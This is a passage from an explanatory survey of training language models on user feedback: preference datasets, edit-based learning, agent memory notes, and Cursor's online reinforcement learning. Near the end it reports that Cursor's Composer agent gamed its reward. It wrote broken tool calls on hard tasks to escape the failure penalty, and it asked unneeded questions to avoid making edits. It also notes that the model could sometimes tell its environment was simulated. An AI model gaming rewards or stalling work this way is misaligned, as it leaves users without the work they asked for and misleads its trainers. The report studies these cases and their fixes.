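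GPT-4o next summarized what the user wanted, for example "the user prefers concise and direct answers". The conversation up to the criticized response became the prompt. Shi and colleagues then produced the chosen and rejected responses in one of two ways. In the GPT-4 version, the rejected response was the one the user complained about, and GPT-4o wrote the chosen one with the summary in its system prompt. In the on-policy version, the model to be trained wrote both, but was given the summary only for the chosen response. Because some users want harmful things, the instructions for the chosen response always included "The response should be safe."

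The on-policy version drops the response that annoyed the user from the data and keeps only the summary of the complaint, which may describe a mistake the new model didn't make.

The GPT-4 version has 20,281 pairs. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train on the follow-up message itself, and they found that around 6,000 of the conversations in this version have no follow-up. Shi and colleagues checked a sample of 500 pairs by having GPT-4o compare the two responses, using the user's preferences as a checklist. GPT-4o favored the chosen response in over 70% of the GPT-4 pairs but only about half of the pairs from smaller models. They discarded the smaller models' pairs that failed this check, which left 11,509 for Qwen 2, 10,659 for LLaMA 3 and 9,194 for Phi 3. They kept all the GPT-4 pairs, so in up to 30% of these the chosen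 response may not be better by the user's own standard.

### How well the trained models did

The team first trained each model to imitate the chosen responses, then trained it on the pairs with DPO. For comparison, they trained the same models on UltraFeedback, a popular dataset whose prompts come from existing instruction collections. They generated new responses to these prompts and had GPT-4o choose between them. The table shows win rates in percent, and the AlpacaEval rates are adjusted for length.

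| Test and model | Before training | WildFeedback, on-policy | UltraFeedback, on-policy | WildFeedback, GPT-4 | UltraFeedback, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, Phi 3 | 24.3 | 29.0 | 27.2 | 34.9 | 32.5 |
| AlpacaEval, LLaMA 3 | 22.9 | 30.1 | 28.8 | 34.2 | 32.2 |
| AlpacaEval, Qwen 2 | 28.7 | 42.6 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 40.6 |
| Arena-Hard, Phi 3 | 15.4 | 30.1 | 28.7 | 32.4 | 30.5 |
| Arena-Hard, LLaMA 3 | 20.6 | 22.1 | 20.2 | 32.9 | 32.6 |
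| Arena-Hard, Qwen 2 | 24.9 | 36.1 | 29.2 | 27.9 | 27.6 |

Every model improved when trained on WildFeedback, but most improved nearly as much on UltraFeedback, which contains no user complaints. The paper's claim that WildFeedback "consistently" does better is too strong, because Qwen 2 did slightly worse with the GPT-4 version of WildFeedback than with UltraFeedback on both AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. The two datasets also use different prompts, so the remaining advantage may come from WildChat's long, realistic conversations rather than from the corrections. The experiment didn't include a model trained on the same prompts without the feedback, which would have settled this.

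General benchmarks may also not measure what these users wanted, so Shi and colleagues built a test from 540 held-out WildChat requests. They sorted requests into 70 groups and kept those with the most typical preferences in each group, which leaves out unusual ones. GPT-4o compared two models' answers, with or without the user's preferences as a checklist. Without the checklist, LLaMA 3 trained on the GPT-4 version of WildFeedback beat LLaMA 3 trained on UltraFeedback in 45.5% of cases and lost in 38.8%. With the checklist, its win rate rose to 50.8%.

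Six experts made the same kind of comparison on 200 conversations. GPT-4o agreed with their final verdicts 57% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 63% of the time. With agreement this low, differences of a few points are weak evidence. GPT-4o had also found the complaints, summarized them and written the chosen responses for this version, so any misreading of a user could affect the training data and the test in the same way. Shi and colleagues published the final version of the paper in July 2026, but its models date from 2024.

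### Treating an edit as a preference

A user who edits a draft supplies both halves of a pair. In coactive learning, the developer treats the edited text $\bar y$ as better than the draft $y$, without assuming that it is perfect. Tucker and colleagues express this as

$$R(x,\bar y)-R(x,y)\;\ge\;\alpha\,\big(R(x,y^*)-R(x,y)\big)-\xi$$

where $R$ is the value of a text to this user, which the developer never sees, and $y^*$ is the best possible response. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the possible improvement that an edit achieves, and $\xi$ allows for edits that achieve less or make the text worse. Suppose a draft is worth 2 points, the best response 10 and $\alpha$ is 0.25. If $\xi$ is zero, the edited text must be worth at least 4.

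Dividing by $\alpha$ and averaging over $T$ drafts gives a limit on how far the drafts fall short of the best responses:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(R(x_t,y_t^*)-R(x_t,y_t)\big)\;\le\;\frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(R(x_t,\bar y_t)-R(x_t,y_t)\big)+\frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t$$

If the model always shows its highest-ranked response, it must have ranked the draft at least as high as the user's edited version. An edit that improves the draft therefore reveals a pair that the model ranked wrongly. As the model makes fewer and smaller ranking mistakes, the first term on the right shrinks and the drafts get closer to the best responses, even if the model is never shown one. The second term remains if users keep making bad edits.

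Tucker and colleagues' algorithm, CoRLL, collects edits in batches of about 64 and makes one DPO update per batch, so it learns as feedback arrives. They couldn't afford human editors, so they used a model trained for each task instead. The editing model sometimes wrote a whole new response only slightly better than the draft, and sometimes rewrote just the last few words. Even rewriting the last five tokens was enough to improve a 7-billion-parameter model's summarizing.

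The summarizer trained with the slightly better responses beat its starting point in 67% of GPT-4's evaluations, compared with 56% when it was trained on comparisons between two of the model's own responses. For a 13-billion-parameter assistant, the figures were 59% and 54%. The results hardly changed when the researchers let the editor make mistakes, even though late in training over a third of its edits to the summaries and over 45% of its edits to the assistant's responses made them worse. But the simulated editor always worked towards one fixed idea of quality. A real user may also add a phone number or a private detail that the model could not have known.

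An edit is close to ideal for the renamed function. If the user replaces `load_table` with `read_table`, the text before that word is identical in both scripts, so its probability is the same and cancels out in the DPO loss. Training then acts on the new name and the text that follows it. The developer gets this pair of scripts only if the user makes the change where the software can record it.

### Rewriting a response after a complaint

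Most chat users complain about a response instead of editing it. Jin and colleagues, mainly at Meta, therefore had Llama 3.1 8B revise the criticized response using the user's next message, and treated the revision as the chosen response. To keep such corrections from applying to everyone, they also summarized each user's past conversations in a short description called a persona. They added the persona to the prompt during training so that the model could learn which kinds of users prefer the revised answer.

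ChatGPT's replies had first been replaced with new ones from Llama, to avoid training on the output of GPT models. So a user's complaint about ChatGPT's answer now follows a Llama answer that the user never saw and that may not have the same fault.

This experiment included the control that WildFeedback lacked, a model trained on responses that Llama had rewritten from scratch without the earlier answer or the complaint. OpenAI's o3 then judged each model's answers against ChatGPT's original ones, taking the user's history into account. The original Llama won 32.5% of comparisons, the model trained on rewrites from scratch won 46.3%, and the one trained on rewrites with feedback won 52.0%. Most of the gain therefore came without the users' complaints. When the models were also given a persona during the test, the feedback made a slightly larger difference, with 54.9% against 47.3%. On AlpacaEval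 it added only half a point, 35.2% compared with 34.7%.

The improvement also depended on filtering out many of the pairs. Training on the users' feedback raised the win rate by more than 20 points with the filter, but by only 2.5 without it. One part of the filter removed every revision that a reward model scored below the original response. This protects the model from bad advice, but if the reward model is outdated, the filter could also discard a good correction such as `read_table`.

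### A dispute about noisy feedback

Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether the content of a complaint helps. They took 20,000 conversations in which users had complained and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, either from the original request alone or from the request and the complaint. They then trained two small models to imitate these answers. The results below are for WildChat data.

| Test and model | Answers written without the complaint | Answers written with the complaint |
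|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Vicuna 7B | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| MT-Bench, Mistral 7B | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| WildBench, Vicuna 7B | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| WildBench, Mistral 7B | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Training on the complaints improved results on MT-Bench, which has short questions written for the test, and worsened them on WildBench, which has longer requests from real users. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already include what the user wants. A model trained to guess unstated preferences may follow such instructions less closely. The pasta example has this problem because the training prompt mentions only a recipe, while the target answer is vegan.

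When a reward model compared answers to LMSYS chats written with and without the user's complaint, it preferred those written with the complaint only 48% of the time, even when it could read the complaint. In their 2026 paper, Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such results partly reflect bad judging. They had two models revise 1,000 real responses with and without the user's feedback. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of the complaints with feedback and 70% without it, while the smaller Qwen3-8B resolved 53% and 26%. Yet when only the revision with feedback fixed the problem, a stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred that revision in 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B.

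The figures for real chats are uncertain because human annotators agreed only weakly (kappa 0.24) with the automatic check of whether a revision had fixed the problem. The researchers also planted errors in good answers, for example by deleting the condition from a database command so that it erased every account instead of only the inactive ones. Agreement was much higher on these, at 0.81, but the judge still preferred the repaired answer from Gemini 3 Flash only 55% of the time when the other revision had left the error in. It tended to overlook small factual repairs and reward better style. Models were also worse at judging errors they couldn't find unaided.

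This is a good reason to distrust filters that let a language model or reward model overrule the user. It explains less well why Liu and colleagues' trained models did worse on WildBench, where the questions were new, with no earlier complaint to resolve. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training, but they only had models revise answers and didn't train any on the feedback.

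### What a pair leaves out

The planted errors also show roughly how much information is lost when a developer simplifies a user's remark. Qwen3-8B repaired 49% of the answers without feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when the feedback described the problem, and 81% when it explained the solution. A method that records only whether the user was unhappy keeps the least useful of these three kinds of feedback.

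A preference pair can include the solution, because the chosen script contains `read_table`, but it doesn't mark the function name as the reason for the choice. If the rewritten script is also longer and has more comments, DPO makes those features more likely too. In both WildFeedback and the data from Jin and colleagues, no user confirmed that the new response was what they wanted.

Once the preference pairs are ready, training on them is ordinary offline training with more realistic data. Even in WildFeedback's on-policy version, the model wrote its responses before training began. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the best AlpacaEval score, 77.9%, came from a model that kept writing new responses during training, which a reward model judged using the user's persona. The same training without personas reached 77.0%, so personas explain little of the model's lead over the 35.2% from user-guided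 rewrites. Jin and colleagues point to the different kinds of prompts, but fresh responses may also have helped, as they did in Google DeepMind's comparison.

Neither project collected user complaints about the models it trained. WildChat's users were reacting to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Liu and colleagues note that few public logs exist for newer models. Jin and colleagues expect major gains from a deployed model that keeps learning from its own conversations, but they tested only a fixed dataset.

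## Agents that learn from feedback with frozen weights

*Learning on the Job*, published in July 2026, makes the strongest experimental case for saving corrections as notes rather than training on them. The researchers work at The Memory Company and tested their own product, Spark, a server that stores lessons for any number of agents. An agent here is a language model that uses tools, for example to search documents or change a database.

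### From feedback to a stored rule

During a task, the agent can search its memory but not change it, so it can't save a mistake it is still confident about. After the task, the same model rereads the conversation and the feedback, then saves a lesson for later tasks.

The feedback has two levels of detail. A verdict shows only whether the agent succeeded. A correction, given only after a failure, also includes the exact actions that would have worked, and the software lists how they differ from what the agent did.

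The agent writes the feedback as a rule, with a situation after WHEN and an action after THEN. For the renamed function, it might write "WHEN a script loads a table with this library THEN call `read_table`." If the rule leaves out a name or amount that the correct solution depends on, the software rejects it and prompts the agent for another. After a success, an agent that gets only verdicts can save what worked. After a failure, it may write only a warning, because the verdict shows that its action was wrong but not what would have been right.

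Spark stores each rule with a title and a question that a future agent might ask. It merges duplicates and removes rules that are no longer useful. When two similar situations need different actions, the agent combines them into one rule that states when each action applies, such as using the old function name with version 2 of a library and the new name with version 3.

The agent has to search for rules by describing the situation, because the software never inserts them into the conversation automatically. The software only adds one reminder to the customer's first message. Spark ranks the search results by relevance and by how earlier agents rated them. A stored correction can therefore fail to help if the agent doesn't search, the search misses the rule, or the agent finds the rule but doesn't follow it.

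### Results on banking tasks

The researchers used the banking part of τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves customers played by another model, here GPT-5.2. The agent must find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents and make the right changes to a database, which a program checks. The best published systems solve about 25% of these tasks, and only about 40% when the relevant documents are already in the prompt.

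Each agent started with an empty memory, if it had one, and attempted all 97 tasks four times, finishing one round before starting the next. The agents without memory could search the policy documents too, so the comparison measures what memory adds to ordinary document search. Mistral Large has open weights, so a company can run it on its own computers, and Claude Sonnet 5 is a stronger commercial model. To save money, the researchers didn't test Claude with verdicts alone.

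| Model and condition | Success rate, all attempts | Solved in round 1 | Solved in round 4 | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Mistral Large, verdicts | 10.3% | 5 | 14 | 16 |
| Mistral Large, corrections | 17.0% | 9 | 23 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 22 | 24 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrections | 39.7% | 26 | 48 | 62 |

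The agents with and without memory started at about the same level, but only those with memory improved much. Corrections helped Mistral considerably more than verdicts did. Similarly, feedback that explained the solution was the most useful in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiments with planted errors. The stronger model gained more percentage points than the weaker one, so memory doesn't just make up for a weak model.

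Mistral often failed to repeat its new successes. With corrections, it solved 22 tasks that it had never solved without memory, but it solved 13 of these only once in four attempts. It solved three of the 22 in the first round, before it had received a correction for them. After solving a task, Mistral solved it again in the next round 65% of the time. Even without memory, the figure was 61%, because some tasks are easier than others. Claude repeated its successes more often, 83% of the time with corrections and 70% without memory.

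In the last round, Mistral still failed 74 of the 97 tasks, although it had received the exact solution to each. Claude failed 49. The results don't show whether the agent failed to find the written rule or found it and didn't follow it.

The researchers also let each model read the other's finished memory. With Claude's rules, Mistral succeeded in 28.9% of attempts, more than it did even in the last round with its own rules. Claude reached 31.4% with Mistral's rules, up from 24.8% without memory. Rules from a weaker model can therefore help a stronger one, here because the two had solved different tasks.

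These results come from nearly ideal conditions. The feedback was always correct, and the same tasks came back three times, though the simulated customers varied what they said. The researchers ran each condition only once and didn't train a model on the same corrections for comparison. Their experiment supports using memory where problems recur and someone reliably records the solution, as at a help desk, but it doesn't show whether lessons carry over to new kinds of tasks.

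### Advantages over changing the weights

A note takes effect in the next conversation. Mistral solved 9 tasks in the first round and 18 in the second, with no training in between. Developers can also change a system prompt this quickly, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when an update to ChatGPT went wrong.

People can read and check notes. If a rule gives the wrong function name, a programmer can see the error and fix or delete the rule, whereas nobody can find `load_table` by looking through the weights. But Spark also writes general rules based on groups of related ones, so the mistake may remain in one of those after the programmer deletes the original.

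Spark keeps separate memories with their own access rights, so a developer can limit a note to the people it applies to. The developer can also keep using the notes after switching to another model, whereas a LoRA adapter works only with the weights it was trained with. However, the notes may not work well with the new model. In an earlier study that *Learning on the Job* cites, memory taken from another model sometimes made performance worse than having no memory.

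Few studies directly compare notes with training on the same experience. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) did so with a robot arm that had to reach a target using camera images. A model that could look up lessons and images from its own past attempts produced the training examples for LoRA adapters. With three of the adapters, the model succeeded 19% to 26% of the time without the lessons and 53% to 55% with them. The original model reached 48% with the lessons and no adapter, and the researchers could detect no benefit from adding an adapter to the lessons. On a harder task, the advantage of looking up lessons was only 6 percentage points, which could be chance. The study trained the weights only by imitation.

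### How well memory works on harder benchmarks

A growing collection of notes doesn't prove that an agent is learning. As *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out, the notes must also improve later behaviour without damaging abilities that are still useful. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured this by running each agent with and without its accumulated experience. They express the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

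$$\hat g=\frac{\bar r_{\text{with}}-\bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average score with or without experience, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible average. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database and scores higher the fewer searches it needs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 8.2 out of 40 without experience and 22.1 with it. It gained 13.9 of a possible 31.8 points, or 44%.

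The benchmark covers six areas, including software, sales forecasts and poker. Some systems kept the full history in the model's context, while others saved selected information. The notepad is a set of notes the model rewrites as it works, Mem0 extracts and retrieves individual memories, and ACE updates a playbook after each problem.

| Memory and model | Average gain | Cost of one full run |
|---|---|---|
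| Full history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notepad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history, GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad, GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. It did work better than the notepad and ACE, but Mem0 matched it on gain at the same cost. Keeping the full history is also a way of learning with frozen weights, so the results are mainly evidence against summarizing experience badly. The researchers tested no method that updates the weights.

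Averages also hide cases in which notes lowered scores. In poker against opponents with exploitable habits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 317 without experience, 340 with the full history, and 115 with its own notepad.

*MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether memory helps a model learn from users' comments. A larger model played the users and criticized the answers of a small model, Qwen3-8B. The researchers saved these conversations, then tested the small model on new questions, grouped by subject or by length. They compared three dedicated memory systems, ordinary search over the saved conversations, and no memory. Ordinary search had the best average score in four of the seven groups, no memory in two, and a dedicated system in one. Many of the differences were small.

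Memory hardly helped, even on questions that users had already commented on. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best memory method raised the average score from 0.800 to 0.805 for general questions, from 0.722 to 0.727 for academic ones and from 0.467 to 0.478 for legal ones. The comments themselves were useful, since answers improved on most datasets when Ai and colleagues put the conversation about a question directly into the context. They helped much less when the model had to retrieve them from memory. Memory may have worked better in the banking experiment because the corrections contained exact solutions and the agent condensed each one into a single rule.

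### Why stored lessons fail

Sometimes the agent has the right information but doesn't use it. In one of Asawa and colleagues' tasks, an agent estimated survival rates for 36 groups of patients from a series of medical studies. The fifteenth study lacked the variables that defined 28 of the groups. The agent had seen relevant evidence in earlier studies, but it treated these groups as not applicable and gave the same estimate for all of them.

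Old notes can also interfere with learning new facts. Halfway through the database task, the researchers renamed tables and changed how the data was stored, much like the change from `load_table` to `read_table`. They report that agents often kept early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong, but the researchers don't say how often. In a sales task, an agent made the opposite mistake and kept overreacting to the latest result. It first predicted flat sales of a bed frame for five years, and one round later predicted growth of about 16% a year.

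Irrelevant notes can also do harm. Ai and colleagues found that some memory methods scored lower than using no memory, and they suspect that unrelated memories in the context were the cause. *Live-Evo* (2026) addresses this by running each task with and without the retrieved lessons, then raising or lowering the weight it gives those lessons according to whether they helped. It stores a new lesson only if repeating the task with that lesson improves the result enough. These checks require extra runs and a reliable way to score them, and a developer may have no such scoring method when the only feedback is a user's complaint.

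Updating memory can also be slow, though much of the delay comes from particular software. In *MemoryBench*, one system usually needed more than 17 seconds to process each case into memory. Another slowed down until a single entry took over 20 minutes, and the researchers stopped it after 12 hours. Keeping the full history avoids this work, but the model has to process more text with every task, and eventually the history no longer fits in its context window. The tasks in *Continual Learning Bench* have at most 120 rounds, so it isn't known how well keeping the full history would work over months of use. Summaries save space but lose information. *Learning on the Job* cites a study by Zahn and Chana in which compressing the context lost 60% of the facts and dropped some instructions without warning.

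*Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) proposes turning the agent's notes into questions and answers and training a small set of added weights on them while the agent works. Past experience can then affect later steps without taking up space in the prompt each time. This requires extra training, and the agent may lose details if it condenses its experience too often.

How memory copes with unreliable feedback is still mostly untested. The banking agents received verdicts that were always correct, and the simulated users in *MemoryBench* could see reference answers or grading criteria. Real users are sometimes wrong, and a false correction in a shared memory could mislead every agent that retrieves it.

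### Which corrections need new weights

The policy layer can change an agent's results a great deal. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested agents on professional tasks with five levels each. Two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, ran the same six models with frozen weights. When allowed to revise failed work once after feedback, the agents passed an average of 28.2% of levels with Hermes-Agent and 16.8% with OpenClaw. The programs differ in other ways besides memory, and the researchers didn't measure how much of the difference in results came from memory. The policy layer can include trained models as well as text. For example, the filter that decides whether GitHub Copilot shows a suggestion is a small trained model.

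"Thin" more fairly describes how notes affect the model, because they can't directly give it a new ability. The model has to read each note, recognize that it applies and carry it out, and Mistral's failures after receiving exact solutions show how much can go wrong in these steps.

Corrections that name a recognizable situation and a specific action usually need no weight update. Examples include the new function name, a bank's procedure for a disputed charge, and one user's wish for vegan recipes. A note is often better than an update for facts that may change again or apply only to some people.

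Weight updates seem more useful when no short rule describes the improvement. For example, Ye and Benton's short stories improved with training but not with better prompts. A user can ask for a less predictable ending, but asking doesn't teach the model how to write one. The robot experiment is a partial counterexample, because stored examples with images helped with a physical skill that would be hard to put into words.

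A developer can also start with a note and train on it later. *ENGRAM* (2026) studies when stored experience should be trained into the weights and when the developer can then delete the original records. For `read_table`, the developer might keep the note until most users have the new version of the library, then train the model to use the new name by default.

How quickly an agent must respond may matter as much as the kind of correction it receives. A banking agent can search its memory before it answers, but a model that suggests code while a programmer types has a fraction of a second, which leaves little time to search for notes or read a long history.

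## Cursor's coding models, retrained from what users accept

Cursor Tab has to work quickly because it predicts a programmer's next change whenever they type a character or move the cursor in the company's code editor. If Tab is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company uses programmers' responses to these predictions to update the model's weights several times a day. In March 2026 Cursor reported doing much the same with Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks.

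According to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build at the end of November.

### Copilot's filter

A wrong suggestion distracts the programmer, so Cursor tries to keep a high accept rate (the share of displayed suggestions that users accept). A smarter model helps but isn't enough, because the existing code sometimes doesn't show what the programmer will do next, and then the editor should suggest nothing.

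GitHub Copilot, a competing assistant, used a separate model to decide when not to show a suggestion. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that this model used logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed number, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. Its eleven inputs included the programming language, the last characters before the cursor and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot hid the suggestion if the probability was below 15%. Nobody outside GitHub knows what the model was trained to predict, but Cursor's researchers guess that it was the chance that the user would accept the suggestion.

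This filter is part of the policy layer, so it doesn't change the suggestions the model writes. A developer can move the threshold from 15% to 20% without any training. But the filter's eleven inputs describe little of the code, whereas Tab has already processed the code around the cursor to write its suggestion. Cursor wanted to use that knowledge in deciding whether to make a suggestion, so it trained Tab itself to stop producing suggestions that users would reject.

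### A reward with a threshold built in

Suppose Tab should make a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Cursor can then assign a reward of 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one and 0 to showing nothing. If $p$ is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

When $p$ is 0.4, a suggestion has an average reward of 0.15, which is better than the zero for showing nothing. When $p$ is 0.1, the average is −0.15, so showing nothing is better. Any threshold $t$ can be set the same way, with a reward of $1-t$ for acceptance and $-t$ for rejection. For Copilot's 15% threshold, the rewards would be 0.85 and −0.15.

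Tab never has to output an estimate of $p$. The researchers presume it forms one internally, because a model can't get much reward without roughly predicting which suggestions users will accept.

A filter can only remove suggestions, but this reward also favors better ones. Raising the chance of acceptance from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the expected reward from 0.15 to 0.35. However, this simple version is flawed because it rewards every accepted suggestion equally. A closing bracket that users accept 95% of the time would have an expected reward of 0.70, while a twenty-line function that they accept 40% of the time would have one of 0.15, even though the function saves far more work. Cursor's real reward therefore accounts for a suggestion's size and for the possibility of jumping to another place in the code and suggesting more there. The company hasn't published that formula.

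### From a key press to a weight update

The reward measures how good a suggestion was, but training also needs to know how to change the weights. Cursor uses a policy gradient method, which is based on this formula:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\;a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)}\big[\,R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\,\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the model $\pi_\theta$ and $J$ for its average reward. The state $s$ is the current code, the action $a$ is a suggestion or silence, and $R$ is the reward. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest. For each action the model took, training finds the change to the weights that would make that action more likely and multiplies it by the reward. The reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, which makes it more likely, and −0.25 for a rejected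 one, which makes it less likely. Silence has a reward of 0 and so no direct effect. The update is the average of these multiplied changes.

Cursor can use the formula without knowing why programmers accept code. It can compute the model's probabilities, and for the reward it only has to record whether the user accepted the code.

It does require the actions to come from the current model, as a small example shows. Suppose that in some situation Tab writes suggestion A 80% of the time and suggestion B 20% of the time. Users accept A in 30% of cases and B in 60%, so the expected rewards are 0.05 and 0.35. The gradient of a logarithm includes a division by the probability itself, which makes up for the fact that B appears less often in the data. The pull towards each suggestion is

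$$\text{A: } \frac{0.8}{0.8}\times 0.05 = 0.05, \qquad \text{B: } \frac{0.2}{0.2}\times 0.35 = 0.35$$

and training correctly shifts probability to B. Now suppose that training has already reversed the shares, so the model writes A 20% of the time and B 80%, but the developer reuses the old data. The suggestions still occur in their old proportions, while the division uses the new probabilities:

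$$\text{A: } \frac{0.8}{0.2}\times 0.05 = 0.20, \qquad \text{B: } \frac{0.2}{0.8}\times 0.35 \approx 0.09$$

The update now favors A, the worse suggestion. A developer can correct for this by weighting each old example by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one, but the estimate becomes noisier as the two models differ more.

Tab's reward comes from programmers at work, so Cursor has to release each new checkpoint to its users before it can learn how good the checkpoint's suggestions are. In Google DeepMind's comparison of offline and online training, by contrast, a preference model could judge new responses as soon as the language model had written them. In September 2025, Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect new data for the next training step, which allows 12 to 16 steps a day.

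That delay probably does little harm to the data, because Cursor seems to make only one training step per release, well within the lag that Lanchantin and colleagues' models tolerated. It does limit how often the model can change. At 16 updates a day, the 2,000 that Guo and colleagues needed would take four months. But each of Tab's updates can draw on far more data, since Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, an average of 25 to 33 million per cycle. Cursor hasn't said how many of these requests lead to a suggestion or how many it trains on.

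### Fewer suggestions, about as many accepted

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), assuming they did the same amount of programming. If they had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

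So programmers were interrupted less, with no obvious downside. But a good filter could have produced the same numbers by hiding 21 suggestions that users would have rejected anyway. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain didn't compare the new model with a filter, or with a model trained offline on the same records. Their figures also don't show whether the accepted suggestions got longer or the code improved.

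Rejections can make Tab less likely to suggest `load_table`, but it can't learn the new name from them. The programmer then types `read_table`, but this doesn't affect the reward, which as Cursor describes it depends only on whether users accept suggestions. Tab has to suggest `read_table` itself before it can be rewarded for that name. It may do so quite soon if the name already appears elsewhere in the project, because the model reads the surrounding code. Reading that code also gives it a way to learn that older projects still need the old name.

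Similarly, if Tab stops making suggestions in a certain situation, it receives no more rewards or penalties there, so it can't learn that users would now accept one. Policy gradient methods rely on some randomness in the model's behaviour to keep producing suggestions in such situations, but in a product each failed suggestion distracts a paying user.

### Retraining an agent every five hours

Composer is an agent that reads and edits files, runs terminal commands and searches a whole codebase. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated programming environments, where it attempts prepared tasks. The environments have to resemble a user's computer closely. Federico Cassano of Cursor explained in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake.

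In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say they train Composer on real use as well as in simulation mainly because users are harder to simulate than computers. A model that imitates users makes mistakes about what they want, and Composer would pick up those mistakes in training.

Each training cycle begins with billions of tokens from users' work with the current checkpoint. Software in the editor records how users respond, and Cursor's servers convert the responses into rewards. The researchers then update all of the model's weights, not just a LoRA adapter. Because the new checkpoint may have become worse in some unexpected way, they test it first. One of the tests is CursorBench, which pairs real requests from Cursor's own engineers and researchers with carefully prepared solutions. If the tests show no significant decline, the checkpoint goes to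 people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data comes from the model being trained. The rewards are still very noisy, and the team needs large batches to make progress. Older data would make training harder and over-optimization more likely.

The company measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, in which different users get different versions of the model at the same time.

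| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay before the response (latency) | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, though the first two are small. If 60% of edits had stayed in the code before, a relative increase of 2.28% would bring the figure to 61.4%. Cursor didn't publish the starting rates, the number of users, the length of the test or any margins of error. Cursor has enough users that even a small difference can be statistically reliable, but outsiders can't check whether these differences are.

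The first measure can also improve merely because the agent avoids difficult edits, since more of its remaining edits will survive. Tab's accept rate can similarly rise because it makes fewer suggestions. A count of the tasks users finished with the agent's help would reveal this, but the company didn't report one.

Composer's next full version, Composer 2, scored 61.3 on CursorBench, up from 44.2 for Composer 1.5, according to Techzine's *Cursor launches Composer 2 with state of the art coding*. Cursor attributed the gain to better pretraining and reinforcement learning on long tasks. A benchmark score isn't comparable to a survival rate for edits, but the size of the gain suggests that updates from real use supplement the usual training and don't replace it.

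### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer also learned to raise its reward in ways that didn't help anyone. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking.

To read a file or run a command, Composer writes a tool call, a short text instruction in a fixed format that the editor carries out. The team originally discarded any training example in which this call was invalid. Composer then began to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty for failing.

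Suppose the model has a 20% chance of success on a hard task, and the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. An honest attempt then gets an average reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If the model makes a broken call instead, the example is discarded and contributes nothing to the update. This has the same effect as a reward of zero, so the broken call is the better choice.

The update rule can produce these broken calls without the model planning them, although the researchers call them deliberate. Each update makes failed attempts less likely. Since the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one, the lost probability goes to other outputs, including broken calls, which never lost any because the team discarded them. The team fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

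In the other case, Composer asked questions to put off risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the agent to ask questions, but only when a request is ambiguous. Under Tab's simple reward, making a suggestion earns more than making none once the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. Because of a quirk in Composer's reward, the incentive to hold back never reversed like this, and the share of responses containing edits would have collapsed without intervention. The team noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward until the share stabilized. It hasn't disclosed what the quirk was or how it changed the formula.

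In both hacks, the model exploited an outcome that carried no penalty. Tab also has a penalty-free outcome, but Cursor wanted the model to use it and set the rewards accordingly.

### Do real users make cheating harder?

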